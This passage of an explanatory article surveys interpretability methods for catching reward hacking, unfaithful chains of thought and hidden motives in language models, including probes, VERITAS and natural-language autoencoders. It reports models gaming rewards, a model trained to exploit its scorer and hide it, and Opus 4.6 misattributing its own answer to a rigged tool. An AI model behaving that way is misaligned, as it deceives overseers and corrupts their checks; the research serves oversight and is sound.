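Simpler tools give up some of this flexibility. *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in September 2026, describes probes for reward hacking. The researchers computed a direction in activation space as a difference of means between simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represented, they looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. The results included a passage about computer makers who design chips to do well on speed tests.

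Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open-weight models and three sets of agent tasks. Its probes caught some cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they also worked on tasks unlike their training examples. Unlike an NLA, they use little enough compute to run continuously. But with hacking this common, their value depends on how rarely they flag honest runs. Goodfire also defines reward hacking broadly, including both reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. The evidence shows that a recognisable signal accompanies hacking, which is a weaker claim than the word "know" in the title implies.

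*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes VERITAS, a method for detecting unfaithful chains of thought. It starts with questions that each have one chain labelled faithful and another labelled unfaithful. At each layer and each stage of the chain, it subtracts the average activation of the unfaithful chains from that of the faithful ones. The J-lens, which links activations to words the model is poised to write, turns this difference into a list of words. For a new chain, VERITAS measures how closely the activations match these words as the reasoning proceeds, and a simple classifier uses these measurements to label the chain faithful or unfaithful.

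In faithful chains, words connected with the question stayed prominent, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful chains, words about explaining and reporting soon dominated. Wang and colleagues also compared the internal trace with a similar trace made from the written words. The two traces tracked each other more closely in faithful chains, although the classifier uses only the internal one.

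Averaged over five datasets, VERITAS had a balanced accuracy of 0.749 on a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on a Llama 3.1 model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, and a language model that judged the Qwen3 chains by reading them averaged about 0.58. VERITAS still gets about one chain in four wrong. At that rate, if one chain in ten were unfaithful, only about a quarter of the chains it flagged would be unfaithful.

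### Who checks the translator

An auditor who doubts a chain of thought and turns to an NLA has to decide whether to trust the NLA's description. She could train another model to describe the NLA's activations, but then she would have to decide whether to trust that description too. Šekrst and Geld point out that this repeats the faithfulness problem, with the verbalizer's text in place of the chain of thought. To avoid it, she needs a check whose result doesn't depend on another model's description.

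Researchers can test an NLA by training a model to hide something and checking whether the NLA's output reveals it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. This is evidence that NLAs can help uncover a hidden motive, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained at the usual depth, two thirds of the way up the model, produced no mention of the motive.

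Success with planted facts may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected mistakes and oddities that models produced on their own. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders did not make its predictions any better than the transcript alone did. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that the cause led to the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where this was true.

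Researchers can test a description of an activation by editing the description, changing the activation to match, and checking how the model's output changes. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

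In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This shows that the activation affects the choice, but Šekrst and Geld object that the vector might work like an added sentence in the prompt. The experiment therefore can't determine whether the original state was a belief about rewards.

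Agreement between methods also supports an explanation, as long as the methods can fail independently. In the Opus 4.6 audit, a calculator tool that Anthropic had rigged returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, as if it had come from the tool. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Feature tracing, which doesn't use the verbalizer, supported the same account. Agreement between a verbalizer and its own reconstructor is weak evidence, because the two trained together. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor in the toy setting with one trained separately, most of the false wording no longer helped the reconstruction, but the true claims still helped.

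Disagreements between a translator and another method can reveal what the translator leaves out. When Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions, a linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. Experimenters don't have to take the probe's output on trust, because they can compare it with a run without the hint.

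Dingeto trains the model under study to keep chosen facts readable by a simple probe. In a small 160-million-parameter model, the probe scored true claims higher than false ones 96% of the time. When an adversary rewrote explanations to lie while keeping a high reconstruction score, the probe still ranked true claims above lies 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a probe on a model without this training. But the developer must choose the facts in advance, so the method can't expose a motive the developer didn't think to include.
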